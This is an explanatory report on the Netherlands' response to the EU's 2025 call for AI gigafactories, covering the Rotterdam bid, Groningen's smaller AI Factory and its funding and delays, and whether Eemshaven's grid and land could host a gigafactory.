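# Groningen, Eemshaven and the Dutch response to the EU's 2025 call for AI gigafactories

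## What the EU asked for in 2025 and what the Netherlands submitted

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for artificial intelligence, with about 100,000 specialised chips. The European Union wants up to five of them, paid for mostly with private money, and between April and June 2025 it asked who would be interested in building one. The Dutch government did not reply itself but left that to companies and promised them letters of support. Four Dutch private parties responded, and the only proposal that has become public in any detail was for a site near Rotterdam.

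No known published record shows a gigafactory submission for Groningen, the main city of the northern Netherlands, or for Eemshaven, the seaport on the coast to its north-east. The EU kept the replies confidential, so someone may still have made one. Groningen won EU money in 2025 for an AI Factory, a much smaller public project. Some news reports confused it with a gigafactory because the names are similar.

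### AI Factories and AI gigafactories

Both kinds of facility run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training a model means setting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running huge amounts of data through it. Inference means using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

*Meerwaarde van een AI-gigafabriek in Nederland* (van Benthem, van Ossenbruggen et al., 2025), a study by the consultancy Ecorys for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, argues that training requires a single enormous site because thousands of GPUs work on one task and constantly exchange results. Delays over a long-distance network make this inefficient. Inference is much easier to split up, so clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 GPUs in different places can handle it. The study reserves the word "gigafactory" for a facility with at least 100,000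 GPUs. It estimates from indirect information that academic and commercial providers in the Netherlands together offered about 23,000.

Van Benthem and colleagues also estimate that 100,000 GPUs can do around 10²⁵ calculations a month. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10²⁶ or more, so training one would take about ten months. This looks about ten times too slow. Nvidia's H100, the chip whose price the study uses, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training, and 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would do 10²⁶ in a month. The difference affects how long a gigafactory would stay useful, since they conclude from the slower figure that a site could train one generation of models, perhaps a few times.

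Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, first used the term "AI gigafactory" in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the Commission also announced its investment plan InvestAI, according to *De strategische waarde van een AI-Gigafabriek* (Stoop, van der Paardt and colleagues, 2026). Eneco, an energy company with its own gigafactory plan, commissioned the paper from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank. The EU was already setting up AI Factories through EuroHPC, the body that buys supercomputers together with member states. EuroHPC now runs both programmes, which makes them easy to confuse.

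The comparison below draws on the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's letter to parliament of 19 December 2025 and its civil servants' note of 18 June 2025, *Beantwoording Kamervragen AI-fabriek en AI-Gigafabriek*. The number of chips for Groningen comes from Kuipers's May 2025 presentation, *Nederlandse AI-factory*.

| | AI Factory | AI gigafactory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Developing AI models and applications before they reach the market | Training and running frontier models commercially |
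| Users | Researchers, innovative small firms, public bodies | Customers at market terms |
| Size | Over 2,000 GPUs planned in Groningen | About 100,000 GPUs |
| Cost | Just over €200 million in Groningen | €3–5 billion per site |
| Who pays | EU, state and region | About 65% of the investment private, at most 35% public; running costs all private |
| EU deadline in June 2025 | 30 June, for a funding application | 20 June, for a non-binding expression of interest |

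So a gigafactory would cost about 15 to 25 times as much as the Groningen project and hold about 50 times as many chips. The chips are a large part of the cost. Van Benthem and colleagues assume a price of €21,280 each, which puts 100,000 chips at about €2.1 billion.

Accounts of the EU's own contribution differ. Stoop and colleagues describe €20 billion of public money for AI Factories and gigafactories together. BeBeez's *Cities across Europe line up to host EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’* (2025), a repost from the trade site DatacenterDynamics, reports a new EU fund of €20 billion for the gigafactories alone. Both are hard to reconcile with the 35% ceiling in the Dutch note. Five sites at €4 billion each would cost €20 billion, of which at most €7 billion could be public. The €20 billion is probably the investment that the EU hoped to generate.

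### The call of April to June 2025

The Commission and EuroHPC ran their consultation, a "call for expression of interest", from 9 April to 20 June 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The Commission wanted to identify candidates before it opened an official call, which it then planned for the end of 2025. A reply was not an application. It committed nobody to build or pay for anything, and the Commission could not award a gigafactory on the basis of it.

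The call received 76 replies, covering 60 different sites in 16 member states. Respondents included data-centre operators, telecoms firms, power suppliers and financial investors, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Together they expected to buy at least three million GPUs, an average of at least 50,000 per site, compared with the 100,000 that the plans assumed. Newer chips may explain part of the gap. Stoop and colleagues express the 100,000 threshold in H100 equivalents, so a site with faster chips would need fewer. The replies came closer to the Commission's expectations on cost. Van Benthem and colleagues report an average of €4 billion per project, with outliers of €9 billion.

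The Commission declined to identify the respondents because their replies contained confidential business information, but it allowed them to identify themselves. Everything known about individual bids therefore comes from bidders who wanted publicity or governments that chose to discuss them.

Several governments supported bids for specific places. The Austrian chancellor publicly backed Vienna's application, which national and local politicians signed together. The Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade wanted a gigafactory in Prague, on land belonging to a telecoms company, and the Spanish government picked a town near Tarragona for a bid led by Telefónica. BeBeez lists these alongside the Dutch entry, which at that point was a private group with an undisclosed location.

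### What the Dutch government did

On 16 June 2025, four days before the deadline, three members of the Dutch parliament for the party Nieuw Sociaal Contract submitted written questions to the minister of Economic Affairs, Vincent Karremans. They asked whether he intended to register interest in a gigafactory. They also asked about funding if such a factory could come to Groningen, including money from Nij Begun, the state programme for Groningen and North Drenthe set up after the damage from gas extraction.

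Karremans answered on 19 June, a day before the deadline, and the lower house published the exchange (Tweede Kamer, 2025). His ministry had already surveyed Dutch interest and held a meeting for interested organisations, together with the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO). The survey found some interest. Companies with a head office in the EU, and other organisations, could reply directly to Brussels. The ministry would then write to the Commission to support the Dutch interest and refer to the most concrete initiatives it knew of. The caretaker cabinet, which had resigned and was staying on until a successor took office, would not itself reply to the call.

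The cabinet could have expressed interest. The 18 June note from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken listed member states first among those who could do so. Karremans gave no explicit reason for holding back. He told parliament that the budget held no money for a gigafactory, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since an expression of interest required none. The cabinet's caretaker status is a more likely explanation. Caretaker cabinets usually avoid large new commitments, and even a non-binding reply would have raised the question of who would pay.

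Groningen's AI Factory, by contrast, needed a real application by 30 June, and the government could submit it only after reserving the national share of the funding. On 19 June the ministries were still looking for that money. Karremans explicitly distinguished the projects, describing the AI facility in Groningen as "geen AI-Gigafabriek" (not an AI gigafactory). The civil servants also treated them as separate, describing initiatives for a large-scale gigafactory in the Netherlands that ran parallel to the AI Factory in Groningen.

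The promised letter to the Commission would be the best evidence of what the ministry was backing, but no published copy has been found. Even the letter might not list every initiative, because Karremans had promised to mention the most concrete ones.

### Four Dutch parties and one known proposal

Four Dutch private parties showed interest through the European call, according to a note that civil servants sent to their state secretary on 23 March 2026 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Positie van het kabinet ten aanzien van deelname aan het Europese AI-gigafabriekeninitiatief*, 2026). The civil servants wrote that the ministry had stayed in contact with the four parties since then, but did not name them or their sites. In its December 2025 letter to parliament, the ministry mentioned only "a number of" private Dutch initiators.

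Two companies have named themselves. Eneco (2026) wrote in February of that year that "several Dutch parties, including Eneco and Volt" had submitted an expression of interest. Volt is the data-centre company of the entrepreneur Han de Groot, whose investment firm made the submission jointly with Eneco. It is unclear whether the ministry's count of four refers to companies or proposals. If it refers to companies, Eneco and De Groot's firm may be two of the four, with two unidentified. If it refers to proposals, three are unidentified. No published record names the others or gives their locations.

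Could one of them have been for Groningen or Eemshaven? Nothing rules it out, but the circumstantial evidence leans against it:

- The members of parliament had asked specifically about a gigafactory in Groningen. If the ministry knew of a private plan for one, this was an obvious moment to mention it, and Karremans spoke only of the AI Factory. He may of course have been protecting a company's confidence, or not yet have known who would reply.
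- In December 2025 Peter Wennink, the former head of the chip-machine maker ASML, published a report on the future of the Dutch economy. Wennink, in *De route naar toekomstige welvaart*, lists 51 investment proposals from all over the country, and only one has the name AI gigafactory. Eneco treats that entry as its own project.
- Stoop and colleagues, writing in May 2026, name Eemshaven beside the port of Rotterdam as an obvious location for a gigafactory. The only concrete Dutch proposal they mention is the one in Rotterdam.

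None of this evidence is strong. Wennink had publicly supported the Rotterdam plan since June 2025, and Eneco paid for the study by Stoop and colleagues, so the last two items come from people close to one bidder. A company that had a northern site and didn't want publicity could have replied to the Commission without appearing in these documents.

### The Rotterdam proposal in 2025

De Groot's investment company, the De Groot Family Office (DGFO), and Eneco jointly submitted their proposal under the name AI Gigafactory.NL. The technology news site IO+ reported the joint submission three days after the deadline in *Official proposal submitted for AI factory in the Netherlands* (2025). De Groot announced the submission on LinkedIn without disclosing the exact location. The newspaper De Telegraaf placed the site in the province of South Holland, near Rotterdam, as Techzine reported in English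 in *AI gigafactory might come to the Netherlands*.

De Groot described the site in more detail in March 2026, in *Rondetafelgesprek Optimaal benutten AI kansen*, a paper for a round table in parliament. The paper puts the site in the Rotterdam port area, near where power cables from offshore wind farms come ashore, and confirms that Volt and Eneco submitted an expression of interest in 2025. The port authority was still studying then whether the project would fit there. So the project had an intended area at the time of the 2025 submission, but quite possibly no secured plot.

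The June 2025 reports mostly repeat the EU's requirement on scale. *Netherlands bids to host EU AI supercomputing centre* (Chen, 2025) gives a figure of up to 100,000 advanced AI chips. Techzine describes a facility twenty times larger than the AI Factories then under way elsewhere in Europe. Neither gives a price or a power demand. Later figures for both were high. NVM, the Dutch estate agents' association, cites Volt for a price of €7.5 billion for the first phase alone and a maximum power demand of 750 megawatts.

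Electricity was the main selling point. The bidders pointed to direct access to North Sea wind power, with a flexible source of backup power nearby. They argued, Chen reports, that this would limit the strain on the grid. De Groot's later paper gives the reasoning. Much of the Dutch electricity network is short of transport capacity, so a very large user far inland adds to the congestion, while one next to the cable landing uses the power before it has to travel. The argument is sensible, but it would also apply to other landing points on the coast. It also leaves open what the site would run on in a week without wind, when it would need a large backup source.

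DGFO and Eneco submitted the plan. Techzine also lists the banks ING and ABN AMRO, the technical university in Eindhoven and the Rotterdam hospital Erasmus MC as part of the consortium, whereas IO+ says only that companies, knowledge institutions and public organisations supported the submission. Wennink and Peter van Burgel, head of the Amsterdam internet exchange AMS-IX, backed the plan as individuals. Neither outlet reported that any of these organisations, including the banks, had pledged money. For a project of the average size in the call, the 65% private share would be €2.6 billion, so most of the remaining work was turning supporters into investors.

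De Groot seems to have seen the bid as unfinished. By this account, about six months remained to complete the proposal, and the final application was due in December. De Groot also said that disagreements among the German partners had stalled a German bid, and suggested a joint Dutch-German model to give the bid more weight.

### How a Groningen gigafactory bid got into the press

The mix-up began when press reports called a gigafactory an "AI factory". IO+ did so in the headline of its report on De Groot and Eneco. Two days later, PONT Data & Privacy's *Netherlands officially in race for giga-AI plant* (2025), a summary of the article in De Telegraaf, opened with the Netherlands joining "the race for an AI factory" and only then explained that this was a giant one. The same reports also presented a private submission as a national one. IO+ wrote that "the Netherlands is officially participating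 in the selection process", based on a letter of interest that two companies had sent before any selection had started and without a reply from the government.

In the last days of June, the cabinet announced the financing of the AI Factory in Groningen. IO+ covered it on 27 June in *€200M boost for Dutch AI factory in Groningen* (2025). Most of the article is accurate, including its account of the supercomputer, the public money and the European fund for AI Factories. But its last paragraph introduces the Rotterdam plan with the words "In addition to Groningen's bid to host a gigafactory", and calls South Holland "another candidacy". Nothing earlier in the article supports the claim that Groningen bid for a gigafactory. The €200 million it describes would pay for about a twentieth of an average one, so the writer, who had covered both programmes within a week, most likely mixed them up.

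Silicon Canals, another technology news site, repeated the comparison and credited IO+ for it. It described South Holland's proposal for a gigafactory as "parallel to Groningen's bid". That wording is defensible because Groningen did have a bid in at the time, but the bid was for an AI Factory, and a reader who did not know the difference would assume that the two places were competing for the same thing. Silicon Canals also attributed the South Holland proposal to the province, although it had come from DGFO and Eneco.

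## The AI Factory that Groningen won

Groningen applied for a supercomputer with about 2,000 GPUs and an expertise centre to help people use it. EuroHPC approved the application in October 2025. By late 2026 the expertise centre was open, but the supercomputer was still more than a year away, and the organisation in charge of buying it expected it to be smaller than planned.

### The case for Groningen

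The Dutch cabinet announced in December 2024 that it wanted a large AI facility in the Netherlands. Early in 2025 Dirk Beljaarts, then economics minister, commissioned a feasibility study for Groningen from the NOM, the development company for the northern provinces, as Computable reported. The research firm Dialogic had also compared a Dutch AI Factory with two alternatives, using existing facilities and buying into a factory abroad. The cabinet preferred a Dutch one mainly because it wanted to keep AI expertise in the country, according to *Q&A AI Factory*, an internal document from about March 2025 with answers for a committee advising on the regional funding.

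The location needed power, space, an existing community of AI researchers and companies, and a region willing to share the cost. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, surveyed the options and concluded that only Groningen seemed to meet all these conditions. The need to share the cost probably ruled out the most regions, because few had a fund comparable to Nij Begun, which Groningen could ask for money. Groningen didn't have the money yet, since its administrators still had to approve the contribution.

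The region's research base was a more ordinary argument. The University of Groningen has an institute for mathematics, computer science and AI, and its academic hospital, the UMCG, wanted to do more with health data. Lifelines, a large northern health study, saw the factory as a safe place to make its data available to researchers. Digityze's *De AI Factory* (2025), a study for the NOM of regional demand, reported unanimous enthusiasm from three sessions with 82 participants and 14 further interviews. This is weak evidence of demand, because the participants were offered cheap computing time that other people would pay for. Digityze also conceded that the region was perhaps not yet a leader in AI.

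Computable reported that Groningen was the favourite because the power shortage was less severe in the north. The committee asked whether the region would mainly be relieving grid congestion in Amsterdam, since SURF also hoped to move its other large computers north, including the successor to the national supercomputer Snellius. The planners replied that companies and research projects tend to form near such machines. They expected about 60 direct jobs, 20 for the infrastructure and around 40 in the expertise centre and management. The €60 million of regional money came to about €1 million per direct job, so the case for the region depended almost entirely on the companies and talent that might follow.

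### The application, the award and the money

SURF and its partners first aimed for a deadline of 2 May 2025. By mid-May they were working towards 30 June, according to Kuipers, who told the Groningen city council that the ministries would contribute €80 million. The ministries eventually pledged about €70 million. The University of Groningen's *AI Factory in Groningen* (2025) reported the pledge on 27 June, the day the cabinet informed parliament of the application.

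EuroHPC's governing board approved the European contribution on 9 October, as the cabinet told parliament four days later in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Honorering EU-financiering voor de AI-fabriek in Groningen* (2025). Roos (2025), in *Groningen gets AI factory*, called the total the largest investment ever in a public facility for digital research and innovation in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken gave the full breakdown in December:

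| Contributor | € million | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EuroHPC | 71.7 | 35% |
| Nij Begun | 60.0 | 30% |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | 31.0 | 15% |
| Ministry of Defence | 30.0 | 15% |
| Ministry of Education, Culture and Science | 3.9 | 2% |
| Ministries of the Interior, Agriculture and Health (2.0 each) | 6.0 | 3% |
| Total | 202.6 | 100% |

Defence is paying almost as much as Economic Affairs. Defence had expressed interest in using the computer by March 2025, but nobody had yet discussed the conditions with it.

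The first estimate, in *Q&A AI Factory*, was €240 million, half of it from the EU. The final European share was €48 million lower, and the ministries made up only €11 million of the difference. EuroHPC granted the amount that the consortium had asked for, so the applicants must have lowered their expectations before they submitted the plan.

### The five partners

Corporaal (2025), in *AI Factory in Groningen advances digital sovereignty*, interviewed Ronald Stolk, the University of Groningen adviser who assembled the team for the application. Stolk's account and the planning documents give this division of work:

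- The Stichting Nederlandse AI-fabriek (Dutch AI Factory Foundation) leads the consortium and is the official host of the computer, according to Holland High Tech's *AI factory in Groningen* (2025). The partners needed a foundation for legal reasons. SURF is a cooperative and may provide no more than 20% of its services to non-members such as companies, but a foundation can join SURF as a member and serve those companies itself.
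- SURF looks after the hardware. It already runs Snellius, and it organised the search for a data centre.
- TNO, the national organisation for applied research, is responsible for data, including work on a Dutch language model.
- AIC4NL, the national AI coalition, brings in users through its business network and seven regional AI hubs.
- Samenwerking Noord, an association of northern companies, educational institutions and public bodies, represents the region and also recruits users.

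The planners expected EuroHPC, not any of the five, to be the supercomputer's economic owner and to decide how to use the European part of its capacity.

### Who may use it, and what "pre-commercial" means

The ministries wanted researchers, small firms and public bodies to use the factory for work in fields such as defence and security, manufacturing, energy, health care and agriculture. Users will apply for computing time through calls, probably separate ones for science, business and government. The planners set aside half the capacity for users from across Europe. They wanted startups to pay little or nothing, and were unsure whether EU state aid rules would let large companies use the machine at all.

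All of this has to be "pre-commercial", so users may develop and test a product on the computer but not run a business on it. A startup could, for example, train a model that reads X-rays and test it with a hospital. Once hospitals paid to use the product, the startup would have to move it to a commercial data centre, with help from the factory's staff. The planners were willing to allow the first phase of production, though, on the grounds that use still trains the application at that stage.

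These rules come from *Q&A AI Factory*, which warns that some of its answers could change. It leaves open how much priority northern companies would get. Groningen's administrators had asked whether paying 25% of the cost would entitle the region to 25% of the computing time. The planners advised against a fixed share because part of the machine might then stand idle while users elsewhere were waiting. The region could still negotiate some priority as a condition of its subsidy.

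### A smaller computer

In August 2026 Axel Berg, who leads the procurement at SURF, said that the supercomputer would be smaller than intended. OOG Groningen's *‘Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek wordt kleiner dan verwacht’* (2026) attributes this to the rising prices of processors, memory and storage, which have made the €64 million budget too small for the original design. Monterie's *Ai-supercomputer Groningen boet aan rekenkracht in door oplopende kosten* (2026) reports the same pressure on the budget. Wilman's *AI-fabriek in Groningen krijgt minder rekenkracht door prijsstijgingen* (2026) describes the €64 million as the budget for the whole factory, but it covers only the computer. The rest of the factory's roughly €200 million budget pays for other costs, such as the data centre, electricity and staff.

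The budget was tight even before prices rose. The first estimate for the computer was €90 million. The later figure was 29% lower, at about €64 million, but the target in Kuipers's presentation was still "2000+" GPUs. At the €21,280 per chip that van Benthem and colleagues assumed in their gigafactory study, 2,000 GPUs would cost about €43 million, leaving about €21 million for memory, storage, networking and everything else.

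No revised number of GPUs is publicly known, so the best available comparison uses the original plan, which had a fiftieth of a gigafactory's chips. Based on the tender for a similar French machine, the planners estimated that the computer would need at most 6 megawatts of power and 4.2 on average. At the same maximum power per chip, a gigafactory's 100,000 GPUs would need 300 megawatts. The planned computer would take up about 500 square metres of data centre floor, which the planners compared to 40 parking spaces.

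This is still a big machine by Dutch standards, about five times the size of Snellius. But it couldn't realistically train a frontier model. If 100,000 H100 chips can do 10²⁶ calculations in a month, 2,000 of them would need 50 months, even if one user had the whole computer throughout. Newer chips would shorten this, perhaps to a year or two. More realistic uses are training smaller models and adapting existing ones to specific tasks.

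### The site on the Zernike Campus

SURF announced on 21 September 2026 that the computer would go to Eurofiber's existing data centre on the Zernike Campus, in the city of Groningen. It passed over two other sites, as OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* (2026) reported. One was De Halm, a former straw-board factory in Hoogkerk, on the edge of the city. The other was at a location in the province that SURF has not disclosed. A permit application for a supercomputer at De Halm had become public that summer, and GIC's *Supercomputer komt mogelijk naar voormalige Strokartonfabriek in Hoogkerk* reported it before anyone had confirmed a link with the AI Factory.

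SURF gave sustainability as one of its reasons. WarmteStad, the city's heating company, will reuse nearly all the waste heat, and the cooling will use no drinking water or surface water. IO+'s *Eurofiber gaat Groningse AI-fabriek huisvesten* (2026) reports that the heat will warm about 2,000 homes. This looks plausible, because a computer averaging 4.2 megawatts would give off about 37 gigawatt-hours of heat a year, and 2,000 homes using around 10 megawatt-hours each would need a little over half of that. Reusing nearly all the heat would be harder because homes need little in summer, although a smaller computer would also produce less.

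GIC's *Supercomputer voor Groningse AI-Fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* reports that SURF expects no additional grid congestion because the data centre already has a grid connection. A connection alone doesn't rule out congestion, since the new computer will draw more power through it. IO+ adds that Eurofiber worked with the grid operator on the design and will use measures such as batteries to limit the strain. This is a reasonable solution for a few megawatts, but it gives little indication of whether the northern grid could supply a gigafactory.

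### Delays and the state of the work in late 2026

The opening date has moved several times. In May 2025 Kuipers expected the supercomputer to start in the second or third quarter of 2026. In November Stolk expected it by January 2027 at the latest. A month later the Ministerie van Economische Zaken gave late 2027 or early 2028 and said the exact date depended on EuroHPC's tender. OOG Groningen and IO+ now report early 2028. Most of the delay was already in the schedule eight months before SURF warned about prices, so component costs can't be the main cause.

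The opening could be delayed further. SURF completed the tender for the data centre in September, but news of the tender for the computer itself is due in January 2027, about a year before the planned opening. Eurofiber also has to finish the facility during 2027. The original plan covered investment only until the end of 2031. If that date still holds, users will have about four years with the machine before it needs new funding. The planners expected such a machine to need a major upgrade after about five years.

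The expertise centre is further along. It helps Dutch organisations get time on AI supercomputers elsewhere in Europe, and is housed in the former Niemeyer tobacco factory, which the region is turning into a centre for IT companies. The first northern organisation to succeed was a knowledge centre for invasive water plants, according to GIC's *Eerste Noordelijke organisatie profiteert al van Groningse AI-fabriek*. This is a modest start, but companies and researchers can prepare projects before Groningen has its own computer.

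In November the foundation appointed Martijn Gribnau as general director, starting on 11 January 2027. Gribnau led the Dutch bank de Volksbank from 2020 to 2024 and then joined the board of Quant, an American company that makes AI systems, according to Nieuws.nl's *Voormalig Volksbank-topman leidt AI-fabriek Groningen* (2026). Lukas Roffel, who chairs the supervisory board, emphasised Gribnau's experience in getting businesses to use AI.

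### Could it grow into a gigafactory?

In its December 2025 letter, the ministry calls the AI Factory "an important first step" towards stronger AI infrastructure in the Netherlands generally. It treats a possible gigafactory as a separate decision.

The factory could help a gigafactory indirectly. It will train people to run large AI systems, and some of its users will develop products that are ready for the market. Those companies will have to leave the factory and find commercial computing capacity, which the planners hoped to have in the same data centre. If many companies reached that stage, investors in a larger Dutch facility would have better evidence of demand than they do now. But those companies would mostly need inference, which smaller data centres can provide.

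The two are otherwise separate. EuroHPC will own the Groningen computer, whereas a gigafactory would be mostly privately owned. The data centre on the Zernike Campus was chosen for a machine of a few megawatts, and the published plans do not provide for expansion to hundreds. Hosting an AI Factory also does not give a country a place in the gigafactory programme. EuroHPC would consider a Dutch proposal only if the Netherlands first committed money through a joint procurement agreement, a contract with EuroHPC for the shared purchase of computing infrastructure.

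## Whether Eemshaven could power and house a gigafactory

Eemshaven has plenty of electricity and, on paper, plenty of land, but its grid lacks spare capacity. A new user as large as a gigafactory would probably have to wait until 2033 or later for a connection. A court case over the land next to the port will also probably last until the spring of 2027.

No published plan for the site is known, so the best available test is van Benthem and colleagues' general list of requirements.

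### What a gigafactory needs

Van Benthem and colleagues estimate that the computers would need 200 to 300 megawatts and that the whole site would use 1.6 to 3.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, which is what 0.6 to 1.3 million Dutch households use. Only the 220 and 380 kilovolt lines of the national high-voltage network can deliver that much. The site would take up 30 to 40 hectares, more than half of it probably for cooling and power equipment, and would need good fibre connections.

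They consider a location unsuitable unless it can arrange two things. The first is a large source of electricity, such as an offshore wind farm, that can cover the gigafactory's entire consumption, preferably through a direct link. The second is a firm agreement with the grid operator about capacity. They think landscaping, noise limits and consultation with residents make public acceptance more likely but don't decide whether the project is feasible.

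The consumption figures roughly add up. Running 200 megawatts of computers constantly for a year (8,760 hours) would use 1.75 TWh, and 300 megawatts would use 2.63 TWh. If cooling and electrical losses add 20%, the total is 2.1 to 3.2 TWh. The upper end matches the published figure, but the published lower end of 1.6 TWh would require the computers to run at about three-quarters of full power on average. The peak matters more for the grid than the yearly total, and with the same 20% added it would be 240 to 360 megawatts. The Rotterdam plan's maximum of 750 megawatts is about twice the upper figure.

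Google's data centre at Eemshaven already uses over 1.5 TWh a year, according to van Benthem and colleagues, an average of about 170 megawatts. A gigafactory would need one to two times as much. But Google opened its data centre in 2016, years before the local grid ran out of spare capacity, so its presence is little indication of how much power a newcomer could get.

Van Benthem and colleagues do name Eemshaven as an obvious place to cluster large data centres, together with Hollands Kroon, the municipality in North Holland where Microsoft has one. They add that this depends on grid capacity and public acceptance, and they did not check how much capacity Eemshaven has left. Current sources give this picture:

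| Requirement | Eemshaven in 2026 | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large source of electricity | Power stations, offshore wind, cables from Norway and Denmark | Yes |
| New renewable supply | More offshore wind on the way, still in procedure | Probably, in the 2030s |
| 220 or 380 kV connection | Lines present, but a waiting list for new users | Probably not before 2033 |
| Firm agreement with the grid operator | None known | No |
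| 30–40 hectares | 400 hectares to let beside the port, plan under appeal | Open |
| Fibre | Good enough for Google | Yes |
| Cooling and use of waste heat | Little fresh water, limits on warming the sea, few homes nearby | Open |

### Electricity supply

The port has several large power stations and two 700-megawatt cables, one from Norway and one from Denmark. North Sea wind farms also deliver a growing amount of power through Eemshaven. RVO's *Jaaroverzicht energieprojecten 2025* (2025) lists the Doordewind wind farm as a national energy project, and RVO's *Posters Usquert Net op zee Doordewind* (2026) shows a cable route for it towards Eemshaven. The project is still at an early stage, and the plan for its environmental research is not due until June 2026.

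An offshore turbine in the North Sea produces about 45% of its maximum output over a year. At that rate, 400 to 800 megawatts of wind capacity would generate as much electricity in a year as a gigafactory uses. This is 2 to 4% of the 21 gigawatts of additional offshore wind that van Benthem and colleagues expect nationally by the early 2030s. They also think a gigafactory could help wind farms get built, because Dutch industry is switching to electricity slowly and developers are short of customers.

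Matching consumption over a year is easier than matching it every hour. In a week without wind, the site would have to rely on power stations and imports, or slow down. Van Benthem and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, since an operator can pause a training run when power is scarce. The owner might be reluctant to pause, because the chips lose value even when idle.

### Why a region full of power stations has a waiting list

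On 20 December 2023 TenneT, the operator of the national high-voltage grid, announced congestion in the west of the province. Provincie Groningen's *Uitvoeringsprogramma netcongestie* (2026) describes two affected parts of the network. Eemshaven Midden covers part of Het Hogeland, the municipality that includes the port. New large users there go on a waiting list, and TenneT expects to be able to connect everyone on it from 2033. In the other part, around the city of Groningen, TenneT expects to solve the present congestion in 2035.

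This can happen beside a row of power stations because the limit is on how much power the grid can carry at a given moment. A wind farm may deliver hundreds of megawatts at noon and almost nothing on a cold, still evening, when demand is high. The grid operator must still supply every customer then, so it needs enough capacity on the lines and transformers that bring power into the area. Power brought ashore can also pass through the region on the 380 kilovolt lines while the equipment that serves local users has no spare capacity.

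The north also lacks capacity to send power out. According to RVO's *Nieuwe hoogspanningsverbinding tussen Vierverlaten en Ens* (2026), so much electricity comes in through Eemshaven that the 220 kilovolt line from the edge of Groningen city towards the centre of the country will be too small from 2030. A new 380 kilovolt line alongside most of it should be ready between 2035 and 2038. In windy hours, a gigafactory in the port would ease the pressure on these lines, as De Groot argues for Rotterdam. In still hours, which the operator has to plan for, it would make the local shortage worse.

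A gigafactory that applied now would go to the back of the queue, and its demand of 240 to 360 megawatts might require further grid reinforcement. The 2033 date could also slip. In *Beantwoording vragen over voortgang aanpak netcongestie*, a set of answers from the climate ministry (Ministerie van KGG), senators quote a newspaper report that six in ten projects in TenneT's 2026 investment plan will finish late.

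There are a few possible ways round the queue:

- The operator could agree to use less power at peak times. Provincie Groningen describes congestion as a problem of peaks, with enough capacity in the remaining hours. Training suits such an arrangement better than inference, since chatbot users expect an answer at once.
- It could take over the connection of a factory that has closed, which van Benthem and colleagues would prefer to a new one. No suitable connection at Eemshaven is publicly known.
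- It could build further east. TenneT still has room in much of the eastern part of the province, according to Provincie Groningen. The bottlenecks there are mostly on the regional network of the operator Enexis, which a gigafactory wouldn't use.

TenneT builds the connections for new offshore wind farms as part of the public grid, which complicates running a direct cable from one to a gigafactory. Even with such a cable, the gigafactory would need capacity from TenneT, at least for windless days.

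Data-centre construction in the port has continued despite the congestion. In November 2025 the province decided that the American company QTS did not need to write an environmental impact report for a planned data centre (Provincie Groningen, *Kennisgeving beoordeling m.e.r. plicht QTS voor de oprichting van een Datacenter*, 2025). In June 2026 it granted Green Box Computing a permit for a building called DC7 (Provincie Groningen, *Definitief besluit omgevingsvergunning reguliere procedure Oostpolder 4 te Eemshaven*, 2026). But these companies may have secured their power before the queue formed, so the notices are poor evidence that a newcomer could get a connection.

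### Fibre, cooling and waste heat

Van Benthem and colleagues write that Google chose Eemshaven partly for its transatlantic data cables and its access to the Amsterdam internet exchange. Amsterdam is about 175 kilometres away, but the distance evidently did not deter Google. Outside connections matter even less for training AI models, because most of the data traffic stays within the site.

Cooling is harder. *Project-MER Oostpolder* (Claus and Koolstra, 2025), a supplement to the environmental impact report on the land beside the port, found no large supply of fresh water nearby. The groundwater is salty, so companies would have to bring fresh water from tens of kilometres inland or desalinate seawater. They could also discharge only limited heat into the Wadden Sea, the protected tidal area along the coast, because the water there may not exceed 25°C and its shallow parts already come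 close. Cooling with outside air would avoid much of this and suits the mild sea climate, although the equipment would need protection from salt and damp. Cooling would therefore probably affect the design and cost more than the choice of site.

Almost all the electricity a gigafactory uses ends up as heat. At 10 megawatt-hours per home, 1.6 TWh would heat 160,000 homes, more than there are in the city of Groningen, 30 kilometres away. Van Benthem and colleagues mention early plans for local heat projects at Eemshaven. Factories and greenhouses could take some of the heat, but it is hard to see a use for most of it.

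### The Oostpolder

The obvious place for a gigafactory is the Oostpolder, 600 hectares of farmland just south of the port that the province wants to turn into an industrial estate. Provincie Groningen's *Oostpolder Beeldkwaliteitsplan 2025* (2025) lists 400 hectares as available to companies, about ten times what a gigafactory needs.

National policy also favours the location. The government restricts "hyperscale" data centres, those with more than 10 hectares of floor space and a connection of at least 70 megawatts. In 2022 the planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, selected two municipalities that could still accept them, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon. Hollands Kroon wanted no more than it had already planned, according to Omroep Het Hogeland's *Gedeputeerde ziet mogelijkheden voor mega-data center in Eemshaven* (2022). A gigafactory would easily exceed the power threshold and probably the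 floor-space threshold, so Het Hogeland is one of very few places where one could be built without an exemption. This weakens the case for moving further east, because most of the spare grid capacity there is probably in other municipalities.

The provincial council adopted the land-use plan for the Oostpolder on 24 September 2025. Opponents appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court for planning cases. The ruling is expected in the second quarter of 2027, according to Provincie Groningen's *Afhandeling moties debat Oostpolder september 2025* (2026). The province has set up a development company with Het Hogeland. Under the proposal in Provincie Groningen's *Project B.V. Oostpolder* (2025), the province holds 90% of the shares and pays for the land.

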